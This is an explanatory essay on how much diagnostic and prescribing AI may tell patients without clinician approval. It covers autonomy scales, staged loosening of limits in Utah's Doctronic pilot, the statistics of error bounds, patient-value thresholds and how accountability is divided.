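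A random sample that finds four errors leaves about 66 other patients with false results, and the clinic doesn't know who they are. The clinic can search its log for X-rays like the four and have a radiologist read those. It can also reduce the harm in advance by stating in every all-clear that software read the X-ray, that the software misses some tumours, and that anyone whose cough lasts more than three weeks should see a doctor. This might help some of the 40 people with false all-clears without anyone having to identify them.

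### Patients who don't know an AI was involved

A patient can't challenge the software's result if she thinks a doctor read her X-ray. In their August paper on sub-Saharan Africa, Brown and Yamoah argue that many patients are in this position. People screened for tuberculosis in Tanzania aren't told that software has analysed their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to request a human check. Studies in Zambia have tested the accuracy of AI screening for eye disease and tuberculosis, but they don't address whether patients knew AI was used or could do anything about a wrong result. Someone using a health chatbot in Ghana may be unable to tell from the screen that an AI is assessing them.

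Suppose the software in Tanzania misses a woman's tuberculosis. She goes home without treatment and may infect her family. When she is finally diagnosed, she may assume that a doctor made a mistake or that she caught the disease after the X-ray. She won't ask for the software's records or complain, so she has little chance of redress. The clinic also doesn't get a report that might have led it to other patients the software missed.

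Brown and Yamoah want patients to be told, in plain words and in their own language, that a computer has analysed their data and that they can ask for a human review. A health worker could say this in a sentence, or the phone could display it. They also want hospitals to refuse any system that doesn't let a patient or clinician have its result reviewed before it takes effect. Nash and colleagues recommend something similar for the UK, with labels on AI reports and a chance for patients to opt out.

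The African paper relies on published accounts of these services, not interviews, and Brown and Yamoah say that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about them. Where a clinic has no one to read X-rays, a radiologist in a distant city could perhaps read only the images that patients or health workers question. If they questioned two in every 100, a programme screening 7,000 people a month would need 140 readings, which would take less than five hours at two minutes each.

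## Who should decide how much the system may tell patients on its own

Brown and Yamoah want patients to be able to ask for a human review before a result takes effect. The communication level, which sets what the software may send without approval, determines whether they have time to ask. The woman with the cough got her message the same evening because someone at the clinic had chosen a level that let normal results go out at once. Her doctor, a hospital committee, the developer, a regulator or the woman herself could have made that choice.

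### Five communication levels

The five levels below are an illustration, not a published standard. The table shows what each level would mean for three X-rays that the invented clinic's software labelled "normal", "healed rib fracture" and "cancer". The software scored each at 99.4%, just above its threshold.

| Level | "Normal" | "Healed rib fracture" | "Cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Doctor approves first | Doctor approves first | Doctor approves first |
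| Delayed sending | Sent after 24 hours unless a doctor stops it | Sent after 24 hours unless a doctor stops it | Sent after 24 hours unless a doctor stops it |
| Normal results | Sent at once | Doctor approves first | Doctor approves first |
| All confident results except grave ones | Sent at once | Sent at once | Doctor approves first |
| Everything | Sent at once | Sent at once | Sent at once |

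At the top level the software also sends results that scored below the threshold, so it no longer escalates anything.

Each step up gives the software more freedom overall, but not for every message. With delayed sending, a false cancer diagnosis could reach a patient on a Sunday if nobody checked the queue that weekend. That could not happen at a clinic that sends only normal results immediately. The two lowest levels also differ in what happens when a doctor is off sick, because the patient waits under draft only but gets a message nobody has read under delayed sending.

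### The published scales

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak created the best-known scale of autonomy for medical AI in 2020 by adapting the levels used for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five degrees as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary of the proposal, describes it as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. The degree depends on who watches for problems, who takes over when the system can't cope, and how wide a range of patients and settings it covers.

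Full automation on this scale means working unaided in any medical setting. A clinic's X-ray software could send patients every chest diagnosis on its own and still not qualify, because it handles only X-rays. The scale measures how much of medicine a system can handle, not what it may tell patients.

Newer scales also borrow from cars. Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *BehaviorSFT*, set out six levels for AI agents in clinics, across which the clinician moves from doing the work to supervising it and handling exceptions. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* says the main danger at the level where the AI first acts instead of informing is that the supervising dentist stops paying attention. Delayed sending has the same weakness. If the doctor doesn't stop a message, the clinic can't tell whether the doctor agreed with it or never opened it.

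The AMA's scale has a more practical use, because it supplies the wording for the codes with which American doctors report and bill for their services. These are the Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel in charge of the codes revised in May 2026, divides software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Autonomous software interprets its own findings, and it comes in three levels:

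- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician accepts or rejects it.
- **Level II:** the software recommends what to do next, and a clinician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action itself and carries on unless a clinician intervenes. A physician reviews how it performs, typically over many actions.

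The draft-only level roughly matches Level I of the billing scale, which most people wouldn't call autonomous, and delayed sending matches Level II. The other three communication levels would all be Level III, if sending a message counts as a management action. A clinic that texts people about normal X-rays would then be at the same billing level as one that texts them about cancer.

The revision did improve one detail by requiring that an override come before the software acts. In the earlier wording of the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, Level II software "initiates" options with an opportunity for override, which left it unclear whether the override had to come first. For a diagnosis, an override only works beforehand, because a message can't be taken back once the patient has read it.

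The AMA's CPT Editorial Panel has accepted 43 codes classified on this scale, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. But Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA's Appendix S* (2026), a September blog post, argues that the scale's categories are unstable because they mix several ways of classifying software, and says the AMA should fix them before relying on them further. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly criticizes single labels in clinical robotics. It recommends describing separately what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without a person, and who can override the system and remains accountable.

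### The York group's three pathways

Jia and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the software's role be chosen case by case, from three pathways, instead of being fixed for a whole product. In "AI only", the software's answer is final and no clinician sees the case. In "clinician only", the software gives no answer. In "clinician and AI together", the clinician decides after seeing the software's answer and the reasons for it.

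Six factors determine the pathway. The table applies them to the woman's X-ray.

| Factor | What to ask | The woman's X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Does the software do a well-defined job on a defined kind of image and patient? | Yes, adult chest X-rays |
| Clinical context | Does anything about the patient matter that the software can't take into account? | Yes, her cough |
| Gravity of the decision | How much does this answer affect the patient's care? | A great deal, because "no follow-up" ends it |
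| Confidence | Have tests shown that the score is a guide to reliability? | 99.4%, if the clinic has checked |
| Known failures of the AI | Which cases does it often get wrong? | Possibly tumours behind bone |
| Known failures of humans | Where do clinicians often go wrong, so that the AI could help? | Possibly the same tumours |

The team considers the type of task first, because some work doesn't suit this approach at all. Reading images suits it, but intensive care mostly doesn't, because patients there vary so much and can change by the hour. The team then considers the other five factors together. Jia and colleagues don't rank them or give a formula, so two hospitals could reach different answers from the same facts. In the woman's case, though, the cough should have been enough to send the X-ray to a radiologist.

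### A bowel biopsy, step by step

Jia and colleagues work through an example with COBIx, software that reads microscope slides of large bowel biopsies. Two of the group co-founded and own shares in Histofy, the company connected with COBIx, and a third occasionally works there. Large bowel biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples laboratories receive, and 30–40% of these biopsies are normal.

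COBIx accepts only adult bowel slides with a standard stain. A quality check sends a slide to a pathologist if it is out of focus or folded, contains too little tissue, or includes tissue from the small bowel or anus. A pathologist also reads the slides of people who have had a transplant, because they sometimes develop a rare bowel reaction that the software hasn't been trained to recognise.

For the remaining slides, the software outlines structures such as glands and cell nuclei, and a neural network uses their features to choose one of five categories. One is "normal", and the other four depend on whether the slide is neoplastic (showing an abnormal growth, which may be cancer) and whether it is urgent. A slide is classed as abnormal even if only a small area looks cancerous or precancerous.

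The pathway then depends on the category, the confidence score and what the doctor saw through the endoscope when taking the biopsy:

| COBIx's result | Endoscopy | Who makes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, normal | Normal | AI only |
| Confident, normal | Abnormal | Pathologist |
| Confident, abnormal | Either | Pathologist, with the AI's finding |
| Not confident | Either | Pathologist, who can ask for the AI's answer |

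A confident cancer finding goes to a pathologist because the score measures how likely the answer is to be right, not how much harm a wrong answer would do. A false cancer diagnosis could lead to bowel surgery. COBIx also gives only a category, such as "neoplastic, urgent", but a surgeon needs to know what kind of growth it is. The laboratory can still use the finding to move that slide to the front of the queue.

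An earlier experiment supports treating grave findings differently. In *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2021), Gu, Huang and colleagues built a tool that diagnosed slides itself when it was confident, filled in a suggested diagnosis when it was less sure, and otherwise left the slide to the pathologist. After watching eight pathologists use it, they concluded that tasks the AI treats alike can differ greatly in importance to a doctor, and that high-stakes tasks need more than a confidence level.

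But a false "normal" can be just as serious, and Jia and colleagues say that missed disease would matter most to patients. "AI only" is defensible for normal slides because a doctor has already looked at the bowel during the endoscopy and seen nothing wrong. Suppose COBIx wrongly clears one slide in 200, and the endoscopist noticed something abnormal in nine out of ten of those patients. Both would then miss the disease in only about one slide in 2,000. The invented clinic had no such second look at the woman's lungs, and the only other evidence, her cough, suggested that something was wrong.

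If a laboratory receives 1,000 bowel biopsies, 350 of them normal, and COBIx can clear 200, pathologists still have to read the other 800. Normal slides are probably the quickest to read, so clearing a fifth of the slides would save less than a fifth of the time. Jia and colleagues warn that trainees who see few normal slides may lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to diagnose disease in healthy people.

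The proposal describes how the workflow could run but gives no results from using it. The workflow ends with a report, so the hospital would still have to decide whether the patient should see it straight away. The proposal does suggest that developers and clinicians should choose the pathways by writing the criteria together, usually with the hospital involved, and revising them whenever the software changes. Individual pathologists would follow these criteria rather than set them.

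### Should each doctor set the level?

The alternative is to let every doctor choose a level for their own patients. Doctors often know things that a hospital-wide rule leaves out. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), NHS clinicians used a simulated AI tool in mock consultations to help them advise actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. One clinician objected that the tool's advice took no account of a patient's mental health or her trauma from an earlier delivery. A doctor with a similar patient might want to give her any result in person, even a normal one.

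A doctor who sets the level also has real control over the messages. Dr Baker had no say in the automatic service and so wasn't responsible for its false message. If Baker had been able to choose the level, Baker would have been accountable for that choice. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that clinicians are far more willing to trust systems with clear boundaries of responsibility, and that in medicine trust can't be separated from control.

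Control over what the system may tell patients includes being able to restrict it quickly. If Baker discovers a false all-clear on Tuesday, Baker could switch the system to draft only that afternoon, whereas a committee might not meet for a month. At the clinic that sends 40 false all-clears a month, each week of waiting means about nine more.

One doctor sees too few errors to know how much the system can safely tell patients on its own. Suppose one "normal" message in 1,000 is false and a doctor's patients receive 500 such messages a year. The doctor has a 61% chance of going the whole year without an error, and would still have a 22% chance if the error rate were three times as high. A doctor who lets the system tell patients more after a good year may just have been lucky. Abandoning the software after one bad case may also be a mistake, because the alternative may be less safe.

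Patients would also get different treatment for no medical reason. Two people with the same cough and the same X-ray could visit the same clinic on the same day, and one would get an automatic all-clear that evening while the other waited to hear from a radiologist, because their doctors had chosen different software settings. Neither patient would know about the settings.

Some settings might go beyond what a regulator has approved. If a product is approved only for signing off normal X-rays, a doctor who lets it send patients a finding such as "healed rib fracture" is using it outside that approval. The doctor could then lose the protection that the AMA wants for physicians who use AI as intended.

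A setting also leaves a dated record of who chose it. Lawton and colleagues note that a doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation will have to justify that in court if the patient comes to harm. A lawyer could similarly ask why a doctor chose a communication level that let the software send a false message, or one that delayed a true message when colleagues' settings didn't. Many doctors would respond by leaving the hospital's default in place, so the hospital would in practice make the choice even though it was formally the doctor's.

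The arguments for giving doctors control mostly support letting them be more cautious than the standard setting. A doctor who knows that a patient has a cough, or has just seen a false message, has a reason to hold messages back. But a family doctor is unlikely to know anything that would justify letting the software send more than its tests support. Doctors should therefore be able to reduce how much the software tells one or all of their patients, but not raise it above a limit set by someone with more data.

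### Regulators, hospitals and developers

A regulator can require trials, has no product to sell, and can set the same limit for everyone. But LaRocco and colleagues note that the FDA approves devices and doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. It can restrict the intended use of X-ray software, but it probably has less say over how a clinic words its messages, and it can't know how many of that clinic's patients have symptoms.

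The developer knows the software best and can collect errors from every customer. But it sells the product partly on the number of X-rays that doctors no longer need to read, which gives it a reason to favour a high level. LaRocco and colleagues warn that if regulators let AI prescribe, developers with commercial ties to drug companies would in effect be prescribing on a large scale. A developer that set the communication level would similarly decide what thousands of patients hear from clinics it has never visited. The developer should publish the known failures and say which levels it has tested, rather than set the level itself.

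A hospital committee has the messages, the later test results and the patients' records, so it can see errors that no single doctor would. It can also set different thresholds for different groups. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for governing clinical AI, gives each threshold a version number and tunes it to the task, the risk and the hospital unit. It describes a confidence cut-off of 0.9 as a cautious starting point, not a universal constant. With version numbers, the clinic could tell the woman which rule was in force on the evening of her message and who had approved it.

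Hospitals have a financial interest, since every X-ray the software clears saves money. A committee of only the managers who bought the product would judge it poorly, so the committee should include radiologists, family doctors and patients. This is harder in a small clinic. Dr Adams, who owns the invented clinic, would be the committee's only member and would have too few cases to judge the software by. A clinic like that should probably use a level that a larger hospital or a professional body has tested on similar patients.

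Clinicians themselves haven't settled on an answer, and no candidate won a majority when LaRocco and colleagues asked prescribers who should set the threshold.

### Thresholds that fit the patient's values

None of these bodies knows how a particular patient feels about the two kinds of error. Some people would accept almost any number of unnecessary tests to avoid a missed cancer, while others want above all to stay out of hospital. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic for this reason.

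The probability of disease at which software recommends follow-up is a slightly different threshold from the clinic's. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) explains three ways of setting it. Programmers can choose one number for everybody, the software can adjust the number to each patient's values, or the software can give the doctor the probability and let the doctor decide with the patient's wishes in mind. Birch and colleagues recommend the third. Focus groups of patients at Stanford and Washington University also rejected the first two, which leave the doctor out.

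Patients would answer a short questionnaire before the examination. For example, they might rate how strongly they agree that they would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer.

A patient's values can be converted into a threshold for follow-up. Let *M* be how bad the patient thinks a missed disease would be and *F* how bad an unnecessary follow-up would be. Follow-up is worthwhile when the probability of disease is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold is 10%. Stanford HAI gives 90% as a possible threshold for someone who is averse to treatment, but that implies the patient considers an unnecessary follow-up nine times as bad as a missed disease. Few people can feel that way about cancer, so clinics should explain what a number implies before letting patients pick one.

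The calculation could have changed what happened to the woman. If the software is well calibrated, a score of 99.4% for "normal" leaves a 0.6% chance that something is wrong. If she considered a missed tumour 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check, her threshold would be about 1%, and the message would have gone out as before. If she considered it 200 times as bad, her threshold would be about 0.5%, and a radiologist would have looked at her X-ray.

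Most people couldn't say whether their ratio is 100 or 200, and a questionnaire is unlikely to measure it that precisely. The focus groups' objection also applies here, because software that applied a patient's threshold on its own would still leave the doctor out. It would be simpler and more realistic for the clinic to ask each patient whether she wants normal results at once from the software or later from a doctor, and to tell her how often each is wrong.

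European data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* applies this right to medicine, and calls a system partially automated if it makes medical decisions but asks for human input in some cases. The clinic's software fits that description because it escalates doubtful X-rays. But it didn't escalate the woman's X-ray, so for her it was fully automatic. A right to refuse would protect her better if it depended on what happened in her own case.

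### Confirm, undo or leave it to the machine

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them, to find out how much control people want over it. The first asked the user to confirm each entry before saving it. The second saved entries automatically but offered an undo button. The third did everything automatically, with no routine way to confirm or undo an entry.

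The researchers recruited 53 people, of whom 32 tried all three versions, in varying order. With each version, they took a medicine on time, responded to a reminder about a late dose, and picked up the wrong medicine. The containers were empty or held placebos.

| | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
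| Safety and reassurance (out of 5) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Autonomy and control (out of 5) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Interruption (out of 5, lower is better) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

People disliked full automation even though it interrupted them least. The differences between confirming and undoing were too small to be statistically reliable. It is unclear what people disliked about the automatic version, because it both removed the undo button and started recognition by itself.

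Interviews with 11 older adults produced different results. Five preferred full automation, three preferred an undo option, and three wanted to confirm each entry. Some who chose full automation had poor memory or found small buttons hard to press, so confirming each entry would be a chore. Others distrusted automatic recording and worried about where their data went. Several who preferred full automation still wanted to confirm unusual or risky steps, such as a change of prescription.

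The study took place in a research setting with no real medicines, and a diagnosis differs from a pill record. People know whether they have just taken a pill, so they can spot a wrong entry and undo it, but the woman had no means of knowing that her all-clear was wrong. An undo button for diagnoses therefore has to belong to a clinician and work before the message goes out. This is the same as delayed sending, which protects patients only if someone reads the queued messages.

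The older adults' answers support giving patients some choice, within limits that others set. In the invented clinic, the regulator could restrict the software to normal results, and a committee could exclude anyone with a cough. The woman's doctor could hold back her messages, and she could ask to hear every result from a person. Her message reported a normal result, so the regulator's limit would not have stopped it, but any of the other three decisions would have. If the message had still gone out, the regulator, the committee and the doctor could each be asked to explain their own decision.

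## When the system may be allowed to tell patients more

A committee that allows the invented clinic's software to report only normal results will probably have to reconsider that limit within a year. The managers will say that the software has worked well, and the developer may have a new version that also reports healed fractures. Unless the committee decided in advance what "worked well" means, it will be relying on impressions, and a clinic that has noticed few errors may not have looked for them.

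### One kind of message at a time

The safest way to start is to let the software only draft messages, with a doctor approving each one. During this period the clinic can record what the software would have sent on its own, then compare that with the doctor's reading and with later tests. This silent trial adds no risk for patients. The doctor should read each X-ray before seeing the draft, to avoid automation bias.

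Before the trial, the committee should write down which message it is testing and for which patients, how many checked cases it needs, and how many errors it will accept. It might begin with "normal" for adults at routine check-ups. If the software passes, the clinic lets it send that message to those patients and keeps all other messages at draft only. A good record with "normal" doesn't justify releasing "healed rib fracture", because error rates can differ between messages. In the earlier example with 10,000 results, 0.6% of the all-clears were false, compared with 30% of the messages reporting disease.

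The committee also needs a rule for moving back down, which should require much less evidence than moving up. But a clinic that returned to draft-only mode after every error would almost never leave it. Suppose the committee accepts one false all-clear in 1,000, and a doctor rereads 1,000 all-clears a month. If the clinic steps back whenever the doctor finds four or more errors, it will step back needlessly in about 2% of months. If the error rate rises to five in 1,000, the clinic will have about a 73% chance of stepping back in the first month. Some single errors, such as an all-clear for a large tumour in plain view, should still stop the messages at once.

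The AMA took a similar approach in the governance framework it published on October 13. Its central principle, which Kallur quotes, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, health care providers should first establish what clinical function the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting. They should then examine the evidence that it can do this and the consequences if it fails, requiring more evidence where failure would do more harm. They then decide what the AI may do, who oversees it and, finally, who is accountable. The AMA wants providers to keep reviewing both the evidence and the AI's permissions, and to expand or reduce its authority accordingly.

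The principle is sensible, but a clinic still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has the most detailed public example of loosening restrictions on an AI system in stages, though it covers prescription renewals, not diagnoses. Since the start of the year, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests from Utah residents to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

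The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug is working, and applies clinical guidelines. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal for the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that AI generated the renewal and can ask a Doctronic doctor to review it. Doubtful cases go to a doctor, and the patient can ask for one at any point. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It can renew 191 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

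The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides have signed despite its title, requires doctors to review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both report instead that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the system acts alone. The drug list has at least nine classes, so their version would mean at least 2,250 checked prescriptions. With 191 drugs, the contract's 250 patients is little more than one patient per drug, though some patients renew several.

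For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after the system sends it. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for these measures. The state can amend the plan in writing. It may have done so, since in August Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases.

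### Results and criticism

The Utah pilot was still in its first phase in August. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for about 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

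The 9% is about 65 renewals in every 1,000 requests. A second doctor reviewed these and usually thought the first had asked for too much. If approval from either doctor counts as agreement, agreement rises to 97%. This way of counting favors the AI, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor probably didn't know about it either.

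After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state has since removed one drug from the list and commissioned an independent evaluation, according to slides in its *Healthcare AI* record.

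The harshest criticism came from the state's own doctors. Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained on April 20 that they had learned of the agreement only after it was made. They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (quoted by News From The States), and called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that the system would have to show consistent safety before each new phase. This is a good answer about the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen after it.

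The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that staged pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true of any sampling scheme, but it is a serious problem only if the sample is too small to catch the errors that matter. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote a commentary on the pilot, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. She also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor changes a product substantially after a customer has accepted it and nobody examines the changes as closely as the original.

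### What a run of clean cases can show

Suppose a clinic checks *n* messages and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

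| Checked cases with no errors | The error rate could still be | Wrong messages in every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the clinic finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so it needs about 4,700 cases to show an error rate below 0.1%. The rule also depends on the reviewer noticing every error. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the clinic needs 5,000 cases with no detected errors, instead of 3,000, to show a rate below 0.1%.

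The rule applies to serious harm, but not to the 91% agreement in Utah, since the doctors there did find things to question. If none of the first 250 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 83. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 leads to a fatal bleed from a blood thinner, and each patient renews once. The chance of seeing at least one such death among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases is about 12%, so the system would most likely reach the third phase before any occurred.

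Besides collecting more cases, a clinic can deliberately test its system on rare ones. It could run its X-ray software on 300 stored images of tumours behind bone, which might take years to collect from new patients. Doctronic could test its system on made-up patients taking dangerous combinations of drugs. These tests can't measure the error rate for ordinary patients, but they can reveal failures before anyone gets hurt.

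### Why old evidence stops counting

Evidence about one version of the software may not hold for the next. Suppose the clinic checks 250 messages a month and the developer changes the model every six months. If the clinic had to start again each time, it would never have more than 1,500 cases for any version and could never show an error rate below 0.2%. With X-rays, the clinic can avoid starting again by running the new version on stored images whose outcomes it already knows. A chatbot is harder to retest, because the patient's next answer depends on the chatbot's last question.

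The evidence is also weaker for new patients who differ from most of those already checked. If the clinic checks 3,000 all-clears and finds no errors, but only 150 were for people with a cough, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1% overall and 2% for people with a cough. The clinic would need to check another 2,850 all-clears for people with a cough, again finding no errors, to lower their upper bound to 0.1%.

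Lowering a threshold also lets the system approve kinds of cases that its earlier results don't cover. Doctors thought that about 87 of every 1,000 requests in Utah had reached them needlessly, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The extra approvals would be cases that the system used to escalate, but the 91% agreement came entirely from cases that it didn't escalate, so the clinic or company should test the newly approved cases separately. Utah's AI office seems to see the danger. TechTarget quotes its view that less caution could improve access in the long term, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen".

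### Systems that make the diagnosis

Prescription renewals are an easier test than diagnoses because a doctor has already decided what is wrong with the patient, and the patient knows the drug and usually how she feels on it. The Utah contract doesn't cover Doctronic's free chatbot, which people consult about their symptoms. In the company's own study of 500 urgent care cases, which it submitted with its proposal, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its first-choice diagnosis matched in only 81%. Experts who reviewed the mismatches preferred the AI's answer in 36.1% of them.

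Skin cancer is a better comparison with the woman's X-ray. DERM, which is approved for use in the United Kingdom, assesses skin lesions, suggests a diagnosis and recommends whether to refer the patient (Partridge, 2025, *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*). A hospital using such a system can have a dermatologist recheck every lesion the software classifies as benign. To drop that check safely, the hospital would need to know what share of melanomas the software misses. Showing that the share is below 1% would require testing the software on 300 melanomas with none missed. If one lesion in 50 is a melanoma, the hospital would have to check about 15,000 lesions to find that many.

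Even then, the second reading can miss errors. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless to them, so a melanoma that both the software and the dermatologist misjudge may not appear in the figures until it grows. The second reading is still the hospital's main source of evidence about false all-clears, which is a reason to keep rereading a sample rather than stop entirely.

Two of the three pilots Utah announced in October come closer to diagnosis than Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an app from Expect Fitness that uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes for pelvic floor problems and then drafts an exercise plan. Nolla Health's app scores the severity of acne from photographs of the face at five angles and prescribes a cream or other topical drug.

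Nolla's agreement includes the pass marks that Doctronic's lacks. Two doctors review every prescription at first. To reach the next phase, the AI has to agree with them in at least 95% of cases and must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't have the drug. The second requirement is a strict test only if the AI sees many such patients. If it sees only 20 and stops them all, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

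The third October pilot, from August AI, renews prescriptions and starts with lower-risk drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. This is closer to expanding what the system may tell patients one kind of message at a time than Doctronic's approach, which spread 250 patients over 191 drugs.

### Who answers at each level

Accountability should shift with control, and the clinic should put this in writing before it changes a level. For a false message, the AMA's criteria of authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm lead to roughly this division. The developer is accountable throughout for defects and for weaknesses it didn't disclose.

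| Level | Doctor | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | For approving the message | For giving doctors enough time to review |
| Delayed sending | For messages they opened and let through | For messages nobody opened |
| Normal results | For advice and follow-up | For choosing the patients, the threshold and the wording |
| All confident results except grave ones | For advice and follow-up | The same, for each new kind of message |
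| Everything | For care once they know of the error | For every message, including doubtful ones |

Doctors' duty to explain the error and treat the patient stays the same at every level. Their share of the damages should fall as the software sends more messages without them. At the top level, the developer should expect to pay a larger share, because it sold the product as able to handle low-confidence cases. The developer's insurance should cover the new messages before the clinic sends any.

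Utah has done some of this. The contract makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and patients keep their right to sue. The company's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But each renewal carries a doctor's name, and the state has promised not to discipline doctors who only lend their names to renewals and don't deal with the patient directly. This spares them a penalty for decisions they didn't make, but it also means the doctor named on the prescription may know nothing about the patient. Officials have been revising the terms to make liability clearer, and Tanner reports that Utah is considering shared liability.

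### The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation start with the shortage of doctors. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, one of Utah's largest hospital groups, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). All but five of the state's counties already have areas without enough primary care doctors. A rule that sends doubtful cases to a doctor is of little use to someone who can't get an appointment. Patients have also told Utah officials that they value getting help from software in the middle of the night and in several languages.

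One argument for letting the system tell patients more is that doctors can make its answers less accurate. Reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better, and some tuberculosis software was so much more accurate than the radiologists that referring doubtful cases to them gained almost nothing. If that became normal, patients whose cases were escalated to a doctor would wait longer for a less accurate answer.

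A clinic can measure whether it has become normal. In the example with 10,000 results, the software escalates 3,000 a month. If doctors get 8% of those wrong and the software would get 12% wrong, full automation adds 120 errors a month. If the software would get only 5% wrong, full automation prevents 90. The clinic can run the software silently on the escalated cases and compare both sets of answers with later tests. It should count false all-clears separately, because total errors could fall by 90 while missed cancers rise.

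The software may soon pass this test for some tasks, or may have already. A clinic could then fully automate one narrow task, such as eye screening, while keeping doctors in charge of everything else. Oskowitz hopes to go much further and expects AI to order tests and analyse the results so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

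### Licensing the software

US law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, which is why Utah had to waive its rules. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change federal law so that an AI system could qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if states and the FDA authorise it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. The bill deals with prescriptions, so it wouldn't settle what software may tell patients about their X-rays.

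State proposals are broader. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and the Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has written a model bill. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants common standards for it, like the years of testing and training doctors go through. Under one approach that Utah officials have put to the medical board, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor the system during a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then police it as it polices doctors.

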